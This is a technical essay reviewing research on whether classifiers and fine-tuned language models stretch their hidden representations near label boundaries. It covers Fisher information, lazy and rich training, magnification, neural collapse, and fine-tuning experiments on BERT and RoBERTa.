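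Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe the displacement as typically small, and it often is. If the category at −1 has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the one at +1 has 0.9, their formulas give a boundary at −0.09 and a peak at 0.01. But with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak is at 0.81, where an item has a 72 per cent chance of belonging to the wider category. In that case, a researcher who tested only pairs that straddle the boundary would underestimate the effect. This could matter for real labels, since there is no reason to expect toxic comments, for example, to vary exactly as much as harmless ones.

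### How much the assumptions matter

The categories must overlap for F_cat to be defined at the boundary, because otherwise p jumps from 0 to 1 there. Goldstone's categories did not overlap, since each level of brightness always had the same label, although noise in a person's perception would make neighbouring levels overlap in practice. Moving the category centres further apart narrows the region of stretching. With the centres at −2 and +2 instead of −1 and +1, the relative stretching has fallen to 0.27 by x = 1, and far fewer items lie near the boundary.

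The argument also applies to a network that has fully adapted to the whole distribution of inputs. A real network learns from a finite sample and may memorize it, giving every training item a probability close to 1 for its own label. The training set then no longer has the ambiguity that the argument depends on. Long training can end in neural collapse, where each class shrinks towards a single point. The argument is about accurate probabilities, but a network may get most labels right long before its probabilities are accurate. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal acknowledge that their derivation leaves out finite samples, but their simulated networks, including one for handwritten digits, learned from finite samples and still showed the effect.

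The more serious problem is that this explanation depends on noise in the hidden layer. If the layer copies x without noise, the readout can double this number and apply σ to get exactly the right probability for every square. This minimizes the loss without any stretching. In the formula, F_code is infinite and the extra loss from noise is zero. F_code normally grows in proportion to the number of units, so stretching also has little benefit in very wide layers, where the approximation is most accurate.

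Some training methods do add noise, such as dropout, which randomly disables units. The simulations also had noise in the last hidden layer. For a large network with little or no internal noise, though, the argument explains why stretching the representation near the boundary could be useful, but does not prove that it must occur.

Noise in the inputs, by contrast, makes the boundary stand out less. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the brightness of every square makes the categories overlap more, and p(x) becomes σ(x). The peak of F_cat drops from 1 to 0.25, and the relative stretching at x = 2 rises from 0.27 to 0.65. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) found that the more noise they added to the training inputs of small networks, the less the hidden layer stretched the region around the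 boundary.

### Stretching as geometry

One can also describe stretching without any noise, by asking how far the hidden state moves when the input moves a little. Let Φᵢ(x) be the activation of unit i for an input x with coordinates x₁, x₂ and so on. The induced metric is the matrix

g_μν = Σᵢ (∂Φᵢ/∂x_μ)(∂Φᵢ/∂x_ν).

The metric g converts a small step in the input into the distance that the hidden state travels. The magnification factor, √det g, is how much the network enlarges a small area of the input space. If every unit has independent normal noise of the same fixed variance, the Fisher information F_code is the metric divided by that variance, so the two descriptions agree.

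A single unit that computes tanh(x), an S-shaped curve, is a simple example. Its slope is 1 at x = 0, 0.42 at x = 1 and 0.07 at x = 2, so the unit magnifies the area around zero and compresses everything far away. Training can produce a boundary effect by moving the steep parts of many such curves to the label boundary.

The magnification factor is a poor measure of the three effects because stretching in one direction can cancel shrinking in another. Doubling a network's response to brightness gives a factor of 2, and halving its response to size gives a factor of ½. If training does both, the factor is 1, the same as if neither response had changed. To separate stretching from shrinking, researchers need the whole matrix, or at least the amount of stretching along each direction.

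Researchers testing for this stretching also need to measure a hidden layer. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues point out in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023) that the output of a working classifier more or less has to change quickly near the boundary, so a rapid change there is not evidence about the representation. As a baseline, they report that in an infinitely wide hidden layer with random weights, the magnification factor depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so before training it cannot follow any particular label boundary. After small networks learned to classify points in a plane, they magnified the areas along their decision boundaries.

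The idea that such magnification might be useful is older. In 1999 Amari and Wu proposed adding it by hand to support vector machines, classifiers that place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training items on each side. These machines compare inputs through a kernel, k(x, y), which is the dot product of their feature vectors. As Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe the method, one first trains the machine in the ordinary way and notes the support vectors, the items that determine the boundary. One then replaces the kernel with

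k̃(x, y) = h(x) h(y) k(x, y),

where h is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the support vectors, and trains again. With a suitable width for the bumps, this enlarges the space near the boundary. It improved accuracy on new items in some small tasks. That is modest evidence that boundary stretching can help a classifier, but since Amari and Wu imposed it, it doesn't show that networks learn to do it themselves.

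Experiments by Brandon and colleagues show that learning labels can stretch a representation near the label boundary, and that stretching may also occur where the label does not change. The input was a pair of angles. A rule divided each angle's circle into two halves, and the label depended on a logical combination of the two results. For "and", the label was 1 only if both angles were in the first half of their circles. The hidden layer stretched space wherever either angle crossed between halves, even when the other angle was in the second half and the label stayed 0. The output stretched space only where the label changed. A boundary effect in a middle layer may therefore come from an intermediate distinction that the network uses, so a control boundary should not coincide with such a distinction.

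### Lazy and rich training

A network can learn labels without stretching its representation near the boundary. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) define richness as how much a network's internal representations change during training. In rich training, the hidden activations change a lot and become specific to the task. In lazy training, they stay close to where they started, and the network mostly learns a new way to read them.

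*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) gives "lazy" a more exact meaning. Training is lazy if the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how much the output for x would change with a small change in each weight. These values serve as features for x, and they stay fixed during training even though every weight may move a little, including those in early layers. Training only changes how much each feature contributes to the output.

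Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's argument assumes that training can reshape the hidden layer, so it fails if training is lazy, meaning that the hidden layer barely changes. In an infinitely wide lazy network, the representation after training is still the one produced by the random starting weights, which doesn't depend on where the label boundary lies. Brandon and colleagues compared lazy training with rich training, which does reshape the hidden layer, by varying the size of the starting weights in networks with 100 hidden units. The rich networks, which had small starting weights, learned to ignore the irrelevant parts of the input, and their geometry followed the task. The lazy networks, which had large ones, kept random projections of every input, and the curvature of their representation was mostly flat with small bumps in random places. When part of the input space was left out of training,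 only the rich networks gave correct answers there.

Why should the starting weights matter so much? Consider a network with only two weights and the output f(x) = v·w·x, in which w·x is the hidden feature and v is the readout. Suppose that the labels require the product v·w to increase by 1. Small steps of gradient descent leave w² − v² unchanged, which determines where the weights end up:

| Feature weight w at start | Readout weight v at start | w after training | Growth of the feature |
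|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.0005 | almost none |
| 1 | 10 | 1.10 | 10 per cent |
| 1 | 0 | 1.27 | 27 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | tenfold |

All four networks change their output by the same amount. When the feature is large, a tiny readout weight is enough to produce the required output, so the feature does not have to change. When the readout weight is already large, a small change in the feature is enough. The feature has to grow substantially only when both are small.

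The same reasoning applies to large networks. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* shows that nearly any model can train lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), the output scale at which training turns lazy falls with the square root of the width, so a layer 100 times as wide becomes lazy at a tenth of the scale. But *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, with suitable scales, even an infinitely wide network continues to learn features. The learning rate also affects whether training is lazy.

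Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks built from many pairs of weights like the one above, with one or more pairs for each input coordinate. Pretraining makes some features large, and fine-tuning starts with a new readout. If the pretrained features are very large, the network reuses them almost unchanged. If they are smaller, because the early layers had small weights relative to the later ones before pretraining, the network can both reuse and refine them. It cannot do both fully, because the more strongly fine-tuning favours old features, the less it can select a small subset that suits the new task.

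Anguita and colleagues tested this on an image network that they pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two others. Reducing the scale of the early layers before pretraining improved its accuracy on new images from the two classes. The last layer's representation also came to occupy fewer dimensions, which mostly overlapped with those it had used before. This resembles acquired equivalence on irrelevant dimensions, but a count of dimensions can't show whether the boundary between the two classes received any extra stretching.

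### What to expect from light fine-tuning

If fine-tuning uses few examples and changes the weights only slightly, the lazy case seems the better first guess. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) with RoBERTa-base, a language model of about 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label. Each task was written as a blank to fill. To classify a film review, for instance, the model chose between "great" and "terrible" after the words "It was". On eight of the 14 tasks, fine-tuning consistently behaved like the linear approximation.

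Malladi and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a pretrained model needs to change very little if the new task closely resembles what it already does. Tasks with unnatural prompts, such as identifying a question's type after a prompt that was only a colon, tended to be exceptions. The learning rate could matter too. Lazy training seemed able to solve the task of sorting news articles by topic, but the best-performing learning rate was large enough to take the model out of that regime.

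In this study, fine-tuning counted as "lazy" if the linear approximation achieved at least half the improvement of actual fine-tuning. That threshold is rather generous and leaves considerable room for other changes. The model was also small by current standards, and the training sets were tiny. The result makes lazy fine-tuning plausible for short runs on familiar tasks, but it is weak evidence about long runs on many thousands of labels.

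Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of them. Malladi and colleagues prove that if ordinary fine-tuning with plain gradient descent is lazy, then LoRA with a large enough correction is very probably lazy too, and follows nearly the same course. This does not show that LoRA is always lazy. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) say that fine-tuning need not be lazy, and add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights to keep it lazy.

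Their results for LoRA on RoBERTa-base are more mixed than their summary suggests. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a moderate penalty of 1 reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.52 and raised accuracy from 91.6 to 92.8 per cent. But the gap between the model's outputs and those of the linear approximation grew from 2.79 to 3.22. A penalty of 10 narrowed the gap to 2.30, with 91.2 per cent accuracy. So a model can learn the labels about as well while staying closer to the linear approximation, but small weight changes do not guarantee lazy training.

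Even lazy training can move the hidden states. In this research, "fixed features" refers to the gradients, which can stay almost the same while a hidden state shifts slightly. Suppose that a hidden state has a length of 50 and the readout takes its component along a direction of length 1. Moving the state by 2 along that direction raises the probability of a label from 0.50 to 0.88, but moves the state by only 4 per cent of its length. If training shifts the two classes by 2 in opposite directions, the gap between them grows by at most 4. If members of the same class typically lie 30 apart, that would hardly alter the ratio of between-class to within-class distance.

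## What happens in classifiers trained from scratch?

There is a theoretical reason for networks to stretch their representations near a label boundary, but no guarantee that they will. Classifiers trained from scratch are the simplest place to look because they start from random weights, so any structure in their representations must come from the training data and labels rather than earlier training. In most of the experiments below, the network did stretch the region near the boundary, but it is harder to show that the labels were responsible.

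### Small networks

In 1995, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin proposed exposing a network to its inputs before teaching it any categories. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues developed this idea in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (2018), using a network with one hidden layer. The network first learned only to reproduce its inputs from noisy copies, then learned to sort the same inputs into two categories. Thériault and colleagues compared the distances between hidden states after each phase.

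Each input was a string of N features, each −1 or +1. On each of k features, all members of one category had the same value and all members of the other had the opposite value. The remaining features were random. Learning the categories generally moved them further apart and drew the members of each closer together, and both changes were larger when k was small.

Calculating the distances between raw inputs helps to explain this. When 10 of the 20 features are relevant, two inputs from different categories are typically 7.7 apart and two from the same category 4.5 apart. The categories are already easy to separate, so the network doesn't have to change its representation much. When only one feature is relevant, the typical distances are 6.5 and 6.2, and the network has to change its representation much more. When almost no features were relevant, the separation weakened again, because the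 network had discarded so many dimensions that all the distances shrank.

Distances within categories usually shrank while distances between categories grew, so a uniform change of scale can't explain the result. The members of a category differed only in irrelevant features, so their convergence is acquired equivalence on irrelevant dimensions. The separation between categories could reflect either global stretching or a boundary effect. The experiment couldn't distinguish the two because each feature had only two values, like black and white in Lawrence's task.

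### Digits that turn into other digits

Testing for a boundary effect requires a series of inputs that gradually passes from one category to another. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning*, built such series from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They then moved in small steps from the code for a 4 to the code for a 9 and reconstructed an image at each step, so that the 4 changed smoothly into a 9. Averaging the pixels of the two images would have put one digit on top of the other, which does not look much like an ambiguous digit.

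They then trained a separate classifier, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on all ten digits. For each pair of neighbouring images in a 16-image series from 4 to 9, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the hidden states. Before training, this distance was roughly the same all along the series. After training, it peaked clearly where the classifier's answer changed from 4 to 9, and the second hidden layer was more categorical than the first. Since there was no such peak before training, it is unlikely that the autoencoder had taken bigger steps in the middle of the series.

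One series could be a fluke, so they made 4,500 more, covering every pair of digits. They kept the 1,650 in which the classifier gave the two digits a combined probability above 0.95 throughout and the boundary was not too close to either end. They lined these series up at the boundary and averaged them. In a classifier with three hidden layers, every layer showed the peak, which was more pronounced in each successive layer. The selection seems reasonable, since a series from 1 to 7 that passes through something like a 4 would be hard to interpret, but it limits the result to the 37 per cent of series that met both criteria.

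Cosine distance is a slightly risky measure because angles depend on where the origin is. In their later paper, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal checked it against Fisher information, which they could calculate exactly by giving each unit in the last hidden layer its own independent noise. Averaged over ten training runs, Fisher information also peaked near the boundary between 4 and 9, and its curve was almost identical to the cosine distance curve after rescaling. They found the same pattern in a series from 1 to 7 and in a classifier with four hidden layers. As the image changed, the responses of many individual units also changed most steeply near the boundary.

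### How the effect depends on the layer

In 2021, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also trained a network on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, which it learned to classify with about 95 per cent accuracy. The test images formed a loop in which a dog turned into a cat, then a different cat, then a different dog, and then back into the first dog. Two of these four changes crossed the label boundary. The other two changed the animal but not the label, so they served as a control.

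In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images were distinguishable only where the animal changed between dog and cat. This is close to the extreme case in which a learner retains only the label. The first layers had no peak at the boundary. They responded most strongly when a tongue appeared in the dog's mouth, which changed the pixels a lot but not the label. The later convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had a clear peak at the boundary but still distinguished one cat from another.

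For larger networks, the experimenters used an index of how well a layer separates classes in general. They measured the distances within 1,000 same-class pairs of images and 1,000 different-class pairs, then took the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions as the index. If 90 per cent of the same-class pairs but only 20 per cent of the different-class pairs lie closer together than some distance, the index is at least 0.7. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

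VGG16 is a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its first layers scored about the same on the index as those of a network with random weights, and scores then rose with depth. This suggests that a null result from an early layer is very weak evidence against a boundary effect. The higher scores in deeper layers do not establish such an effect, because global stretching or acquired equivalence could also produce them.

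The theory relies on noise in the hidden layers, and several of these networks were trained with dropout, which adds such noise. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained digit classifiers without dropout, the same index still rose with training and with depth, though slightly less steeply. Noise therefore seems to help the classes separate but isn't necessary. Repeating the morphing experiment without dropout would have been more informative, since the theory concerns the peak at the boundary.

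### Magnification near the boundary

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured stretching with the magnification factor. They found the effect in tasks ranging from points in a plane to colour photographs, but it was clearer in some tasks than in others.

In the simplest task, a network learned to label 400 points according to whether they lay above or below a wavy line. Before training, the regions of high magnification had no clear relation to the line. Afterwards, magnification was highest near the line's peaks. A network with five hidden units followed the wave only roughly, while one with 250 had a clear ridge of high magnification along it.

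Width had the opposite effect in another task, which had only four training points, at the corners of a square. Opposite corners had the same label and neighbouring corners had different ones. As Zavatone-Veth and colleagues increased the hidden layer from 10 to 500 units, the magnification became increasingly symmetrical around the centre and lost its relation to the boundary. The wide networks still learned the labels, but without a boundary effect, as one would expect from lazy training.

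For MNIST, the researchers trained a network with 2,000 hidden units to more than 95 per cent accuracy and blended pairs of digits pixel by pixel. After training, magnification peaked near the middle of the blend, roughly where the predicted digit changed. But the middle of a blend is also where the image looks least like a real digit, so the network might magnify anything unfamiliar rather than class boundaries specifically.

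Two further tests make it less likely that magnification rises simply because blended images look unnatural. One used ambiguous digits that another network had generated to look like plausible handwriting. Magnification was higher on average for these than for ordinary digits, although generated images may be unusual in other ways. The better test used photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Blends of three frogs look just as unnatural as blends of a frog, a horse and a car, but magnification varied only slightly across the frog blends. It did rise in blends of three aeroplanes, some of which the network mistook for ships. Magnification therefore follows the boundary that the network has learned, even where that boundary is wrong.

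The network for these photographs was ResNet-34, which classified about 92 per cent of new images correctly. Magnification was again highest near the class boundaries, and the contrast increased through the network's four blocks of layers. But Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe the pattern as "less clear" than for digits, and the boundaries were much more convoluted. They could examine only lines and planes through a 3,072-dimensional space. An exact calculation for one image in a larger network such as ResNet-50 needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory. I would therefore put more weight on the digit results.

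The word "magnify" can also mislead. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues followed three photographs (a dog, a frog and a car) through training, and the magnification factor fell at all three. The region near the boundary was therefore large relative to its surroundings, but it may not have grown in absolute terms. The factor can fall even if the network becomes more sensitive to what distinguishes a dog from a frog. The last hidden layer of ResNet-34 has 512 units, so the factor multiplies the stretching in 512 directions. If 511 of them shrink by 1 per cent each and the other stretches a hundredfold, the product falls to about 0.59.

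It is also unclear what counts as far from a boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest changes that would make a network misclassify a CIFAR-10 photograph. They found the nearest boundary, then searched for the next nearest in a series of new directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes were still hard to see after 50 directions. A picture in the middle of the "dog" region on a morph from dog to cat may therefore be very close to a boundary in another direction. Paiton and colleagues measured boundaries in the space of images, not the stretching of hidden layers, so their results don't count against a boundary effect, but they do mean that a peak along one path describes only that path.

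### Stretching without labels

Networks can also show the same pattern without any labels, which is a more serious complication. Barlow Twins is a self-supervised method, so it learns from images alone. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to represent both copies in the same way while keeping its units from duplicating one another. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 this way on CIFAR-10. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's representations, and this classifier labelled 70 per cent of new images correctly. Magnification was highest near the classifier's boundaries, even though the network itself was trained without class labels.

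The match between stretching and boundaries may reflect the structure of the images and the way the classifier was fitted. Photographs of frogs may already resemble one another more than they resemble photographs of cars. A network that learns to group similar images will leave gaps between the groups, and its hidden state will change quickly as an image crosses a gap. A classifier fitted afterwards will tend to put its boundaries in the same gaps.

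With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, magnification instead dipped at the boundaries. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect this is because SimCLR places its representations on a sphere, where straight-line distance may be the wrong measure. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

A comparison with random weights is therefore too weak to show that labels caused the stretching. A better comparison is with a network that has learned from the same inputs without labels, which Thériault and colleagues used in their small simulations. The digit and photograph experiments show convincingly that trained classifiers have a boundary effect, but because they lack this control, they don't show how much of it is acquired distinctiveness.

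### Does the stretching help with new inputs?

Only the rich networks of Brandon and colleagues gave correct answers in a region left out of training, because they learned to ignore the cosine of each angle. The networks received each angle as a cosine and a sine, and in the basic version of the task only the sign of the sine mattered. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees have the same sine, 0.87, and differ only in their cosines, so the rich networks treated them as nearly the same input. When they learned the right answer for one, they also got the other right. The lazy networks kept the cosines, so they could not generalize in this way.

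This success seems to come at least as much from acquired equivalence on the irrelevant coordinate as from stretching at the boundary. The experiment can't separate their effects because changing the size of the starting weights altered both. Networks with one and two hidden layers learned one of the tasks about equally well but stretched the input space in different patterns, so a task can be learned with more than one geometry.

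It remains unclear whether boundary stretching improves accuracy in realistic classifiers. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that it could do harm if it made a network too sensitive to small changes in its input.

### Neural collapse

The boundary experiments provide little evidence about items well inside a category. For those items, Papyan and colleagues described an effect called neural collapse in 2020. If training continues after a classifier gets every training example right, the last-layer representations of each class converge towards a single point. The class averages also become equally far apart. With five classes, the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, approaches 104 degrees. In a fully collapsed network, the average representation of cats is therefore as far from that of dogs as from that of ships.

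Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, use a standard measure of the shrinkage:

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

C is the number of classes. Σ_W describes how items vary around their own class average, and Σ_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like division but skips directions in which the class averages don't differ. Tr adds up the results for the remaining directions.

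With two classes and a single coordinate, NC₁ is half the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance. Suppose the class averages are 3 apart, so the between-class variance is 1.5² = 2.25, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5. NC₁ is then ½ × 0.25 / 2.25, or about 0.06. Doubling every distance leaves NC₁ unchanged, so growth in overall scale can't be mistaken for collapse.

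However, an NC₁ near zero doesn't prove that a class has become a single point. In the earlier example of four squares, with brightness and size as coordinates, the dark squares are at (1, 1) and (1, 3) and the light ones at (4, 1) and (4, 3). The class averages differ only in brightness, and members of a class differ only in size. NC₁ doesn't count variation in size here because the class averages have the same size, so it is exactly 0 even though the members of each class are 2 apart.

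Theoretical work on collapse mostly leaves out the inputs. It assumes that training can place the representation of each training example anywhere, then derives the arrangement that minimizes the loss. That arrangement depends only on the labels. If real networks behaved exactly like this, training would erase every difference between the representations of examples with the same label.

### Ten classes under five labels

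Yang and colleagues tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five labels. Aeroplanes shared a label with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on these labels alone, so no training label distinguished an aeroplane from a dog.

The network first formed ten clusters, matching the original classes. After it had learned all the training labels, these merged into five, and the usual measures indicated neural collapse. This sequence is good evidence of acquired equivalence, because the network had separated aeroplanes from dogs before their shared label caused them to merge.

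The merger was incomplete, since two dogs were still closer together on average than a dog and an aeroplane. Each of the five clusters contained two smaller ones, one for each original class, and this structure remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

To find out how much information remained, Yang and colleagues used an algorithm that split each of the five clusters in two without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the resulting ten groups. The classifier identified the original classes of new images with over 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. However, the algorithm was set up to find two classes under each label. The task was also fairly easy because four of the five labels joined an animal to a vehicle, and these are easier to tell apart than two breeds of dog.

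A small difference between clusters can still be easy to recover if the images within each cluster vary much less. Suppose that the aeroplane and dog clusters, which share a label, are 10 apart, that images within each have a standard deviation of 1, and that other labels are 20 away. If training shrinks the first two figures to 0.1 and 0.01, the difference between aeroplanes and dogs falls from half the distance between labels to a two-hundredth of it. But it is still ten standard deviations, so a classifier can separate the two as easily as before.

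This looks like strong acquired equivalence when measured by distance, but there may be hardly any effect on a measure closer to d′, which compares a difference with the variation around it. On that second measure, networks look less different from people, whose ability to tell apart items in the same category does not decline on average. The comparison has limits, because a small difference is useful only if later processing can detect it. For example, noise of size 0.1 in the last layer would leave the labels intact but make aeroplanes hard to tell from dogs.

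Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, splitting each of the ten classes at random into two labels. The network again formed ten clusters first, but later its representations of the training images split into twenty. The two halves of a class such as "dog" had no systematic difference, so only the labels could have caused the second split.

That result applies only to images the network has memorized, since no feature of a new dog image could indicate which half it belongs to. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary neural collapse extends to new images. Yang and colleagues cite Hui and colleagues (2022), who found it only in the training set, and Galanti and colleagues (2021), who found it in new images and even in new classes.

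### Does stronger separation make features less reusable?

If a classifier shrinks differences that its labels ignore, its representations might be less useful for a new task that depends on those differences. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest using their index of class separation to decide which layers to reuse. Early layers, which score low, should be general enough to keep, while later layers may need retraining. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it.

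Yang and colleagues' Coarse CIFAR-10 experiment suggests the opposite. The representations collapsed under training with five labels, but they still worked well for telling apart the original ten classes, which depends entirely on differences the five labels ignored. Galanti and colleagues also treated collapse as helpful for learning new classes from a few examples. But the networks that learned to ignore cosines in Brandon and colleagues' experiment would presumably do badly at a task that needed them.

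These results are compatible if the harm depends on how completely the network has discarded a difference. A new linear classifier can use a faint difference by giving it a large weight. A method that compares raw distances, such as looking up the most similar known example, may miss it because the old label would dominate the comparison. None of these experiments compared networks that differed only in how strongly they separated their classes, so they can't establish a general trade-off.

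### Which effects are reliable?

Of the three effects, acquired equivalence has the strongest support in classifiers, at least by measures of distance, but the weakest in people. It appeared in Thériault and colleagues' small networks, in the last layer of the cat and dog classifier, and in the merging of ten clusters into five.

The boundary effect is also fairly reliable in the later layers of classifiers whose hidden layers adapt to the task. It is clearest for digits and less clear for photographs. Early convolutional layers may not show it, and very wide networks can learn their labels without it. The main doubt is whether labels cause the effect, because Barlow Twins produced a similar pattern without them.

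Global stretching, the best-supported effect in people, is the hardest to find here, partly because of the measures used. Cosine distance, NC₁ and the index of class separation are all unaffected by overall scale, and the magnification factor mixes the relevant direction with hundreds of others. But the cat and dog experiment offers some direct evidence against global stretching in the last hidden layer. Neighbouring images on the dog side became almost indistinguishable up to the point where the label changed, whereas stretching the whole dimension from dog to cat should have made them easier to tell apart.

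## Does fine-tuning a pretrained language model on labels have the same effect?

Unlike a classifier trained from scratch, a pretrained language model may separate toxic from harmless comments before it learns any labels. A boundary that researchers find after fine-tuning may therefore have formed during pretraining.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that when language models read instructions for different tasks, their hidden states form a separate cluster for each task. A linear probe could tell the clusters apart with over 98 per cent accuracy. The clusters were present in the base models as well as in models that had received further training. Someone who examined only the further-trained models could easily have concluded that the further training had created the clusters.

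A pretrained model also needs to change less to fit the labels. If its hidden states already separate them, fine-tuning could be lazy, meaning that it leaves those states almost unchanged.

### Label clusters in BERT

Zhou and Srikumar (2021) ran an early direct test in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*. BERT is a family of language models that learn by filling in missing words. Zhou and Srikumar took five versions, from BERT-tiny (2 layers, 4.4 million parameters) to BERT-base (12 layers, 110 million), and fine-tuned each separately on five tasks: tagging words with their part of speech, naming the grammatical relation between two words, two closely related tasks of classifying the meaning of prepositions by "role" and by "function", and sorting questions into 50 types (the TREC-50 dataset).

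They measured the geometry with an algorithm that divides the hidden states into clusters. Each cluster contains items with only one label, and the regions the clusters span cannot overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, flat boundaries are enough to separate the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, the items with at least one label are split into separate groups, with items of other labels between them. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty band that fits between them.

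In BERT-tiny, the TREC-50 questions formed 399 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, which is almost one per label. The words in the part-of-speech task went from 3,936 clusters to 20. Even in BERT-base, the number of question clusters fell from 162 to 51. Fine-tuning therefore gathered scattered items with the same label into one place.

On the other four tasks, BERT-base had exactly one cluster per label from the start, so a new output layer could have separated the labels in the training data without any change to the hidden states. Fine-tuning still moved every label further from its nearest neighbour. The clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, which a uniform change of scale would not produce. Training can keep moving clusters apart after the labels are separable because cross-entropy continues to fall as the model becomes more certain of the correct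 label, and moving the clusters apart is one way to increase that certainty.

The empty band between two clusters can widen because the clusters move apart or because they shrink. If their centres are 10 apart and each cluster extends 4 towards the other, the band is 2 wide. If each cluster then shrinks until it extends only 2, the band becomes 6 wide, although the centres have not moved. Zhou and Srikumar tracked the centres of three parts of speech and found that they moved apart. But they did not study the structure within clusters, so it is hard to tell how much of the widening came from separation and how much from shrinking.

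The early layers changed little, and the later layers kept some of their old layout. Zhou and Srikumar compared the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning, and the correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the later layers. They conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement. This is slightly generous, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Still, the correlation suggests that the models were well short of neural collapse, which would have made all the labels equally far apart. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also found no strong evidence of collapse when BERT-base was trained for a normal length of time on toxic comments or on pairs of sentences.

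Some of the new arrangement applied only to the training examples. In BERT-base, the correlation between training and test items in the distances between parts of speech fell from 0.97 before fine-tuning to 0.70 afterwards. For preposition roles it fell from 0.82 to 0.52. The lowest correlation, 0.44, came from BERT-small on preposition functions, the only case where fine-tuning reduced accuracy on new items (from 86.3 to 85.1 per cent). One case can't establish a link between low correlation and reduced accuracy, but it is a good reason to measure separation on items the model did not train on.

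### Distinctions that the labels ignore

Zhou and Srikumar's most informative experiment tested one set of labels after training on another. They took three copies of BERT-base and fine-tuned one on preposition functions, one on preposition roles, and one on parts of speech. In all three they then measured the distance from each of the 40 function labels to its nearest neighbour, and trained a fresh classifier to predict the functions from the hidden states:

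| Fine-tuned on | Distances that grew | Distances that shrank | Average change | Accuracy on functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition functions | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition roles | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech training gives every preposition the same label. It moved the parts of speech apart and drew the different kinds of preposition together. The second change is acquired equivalence, and it appeared for all 40 labels.

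The experiment nearly has a control boundary. The distances between functions grew most when the labels marked the distinctions between them, grew less when the labels marked similar distinctions, and shrank when the labels ignored those distinctions, so the labels must have determined much of the change. Where the distances shrank, the fresh classifier also became less accurate. In the image network trained on merged classes, by contrast, the original classes remained easy to recover.

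Zhou and Srikumar measured only the distances between whole clusters, so their experiment could not show whether fine-tuning stretches the space near a boundary more than elsewhere. Testing this would require a graded series like the images that turned from a 4 into a 9.

### Borderline tweets

Text is hard to vary so smoothly, but some texts naturally fall near a boundary. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) used 10,753 tweets about subjects such as COVID-19 and the 2020 US election. Five people had judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority view became the label. In the test set, the judges were unanimous on 1,292 tweets and split three to two on 856. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's argument would predict extra stretching around the disputed tweets.

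Rair and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT, with a learning rate one-fifteenth of Zhou and Srikumar's. They then used a method called Mapper to map how its last hidden layer represents tweets. Their main version lines the tweets up along a single direction, divides that line into 40 overlapping intervals, and groups similar tweets within each interval. It then links groups that share a tweet, and each set of linked groups forms a region.

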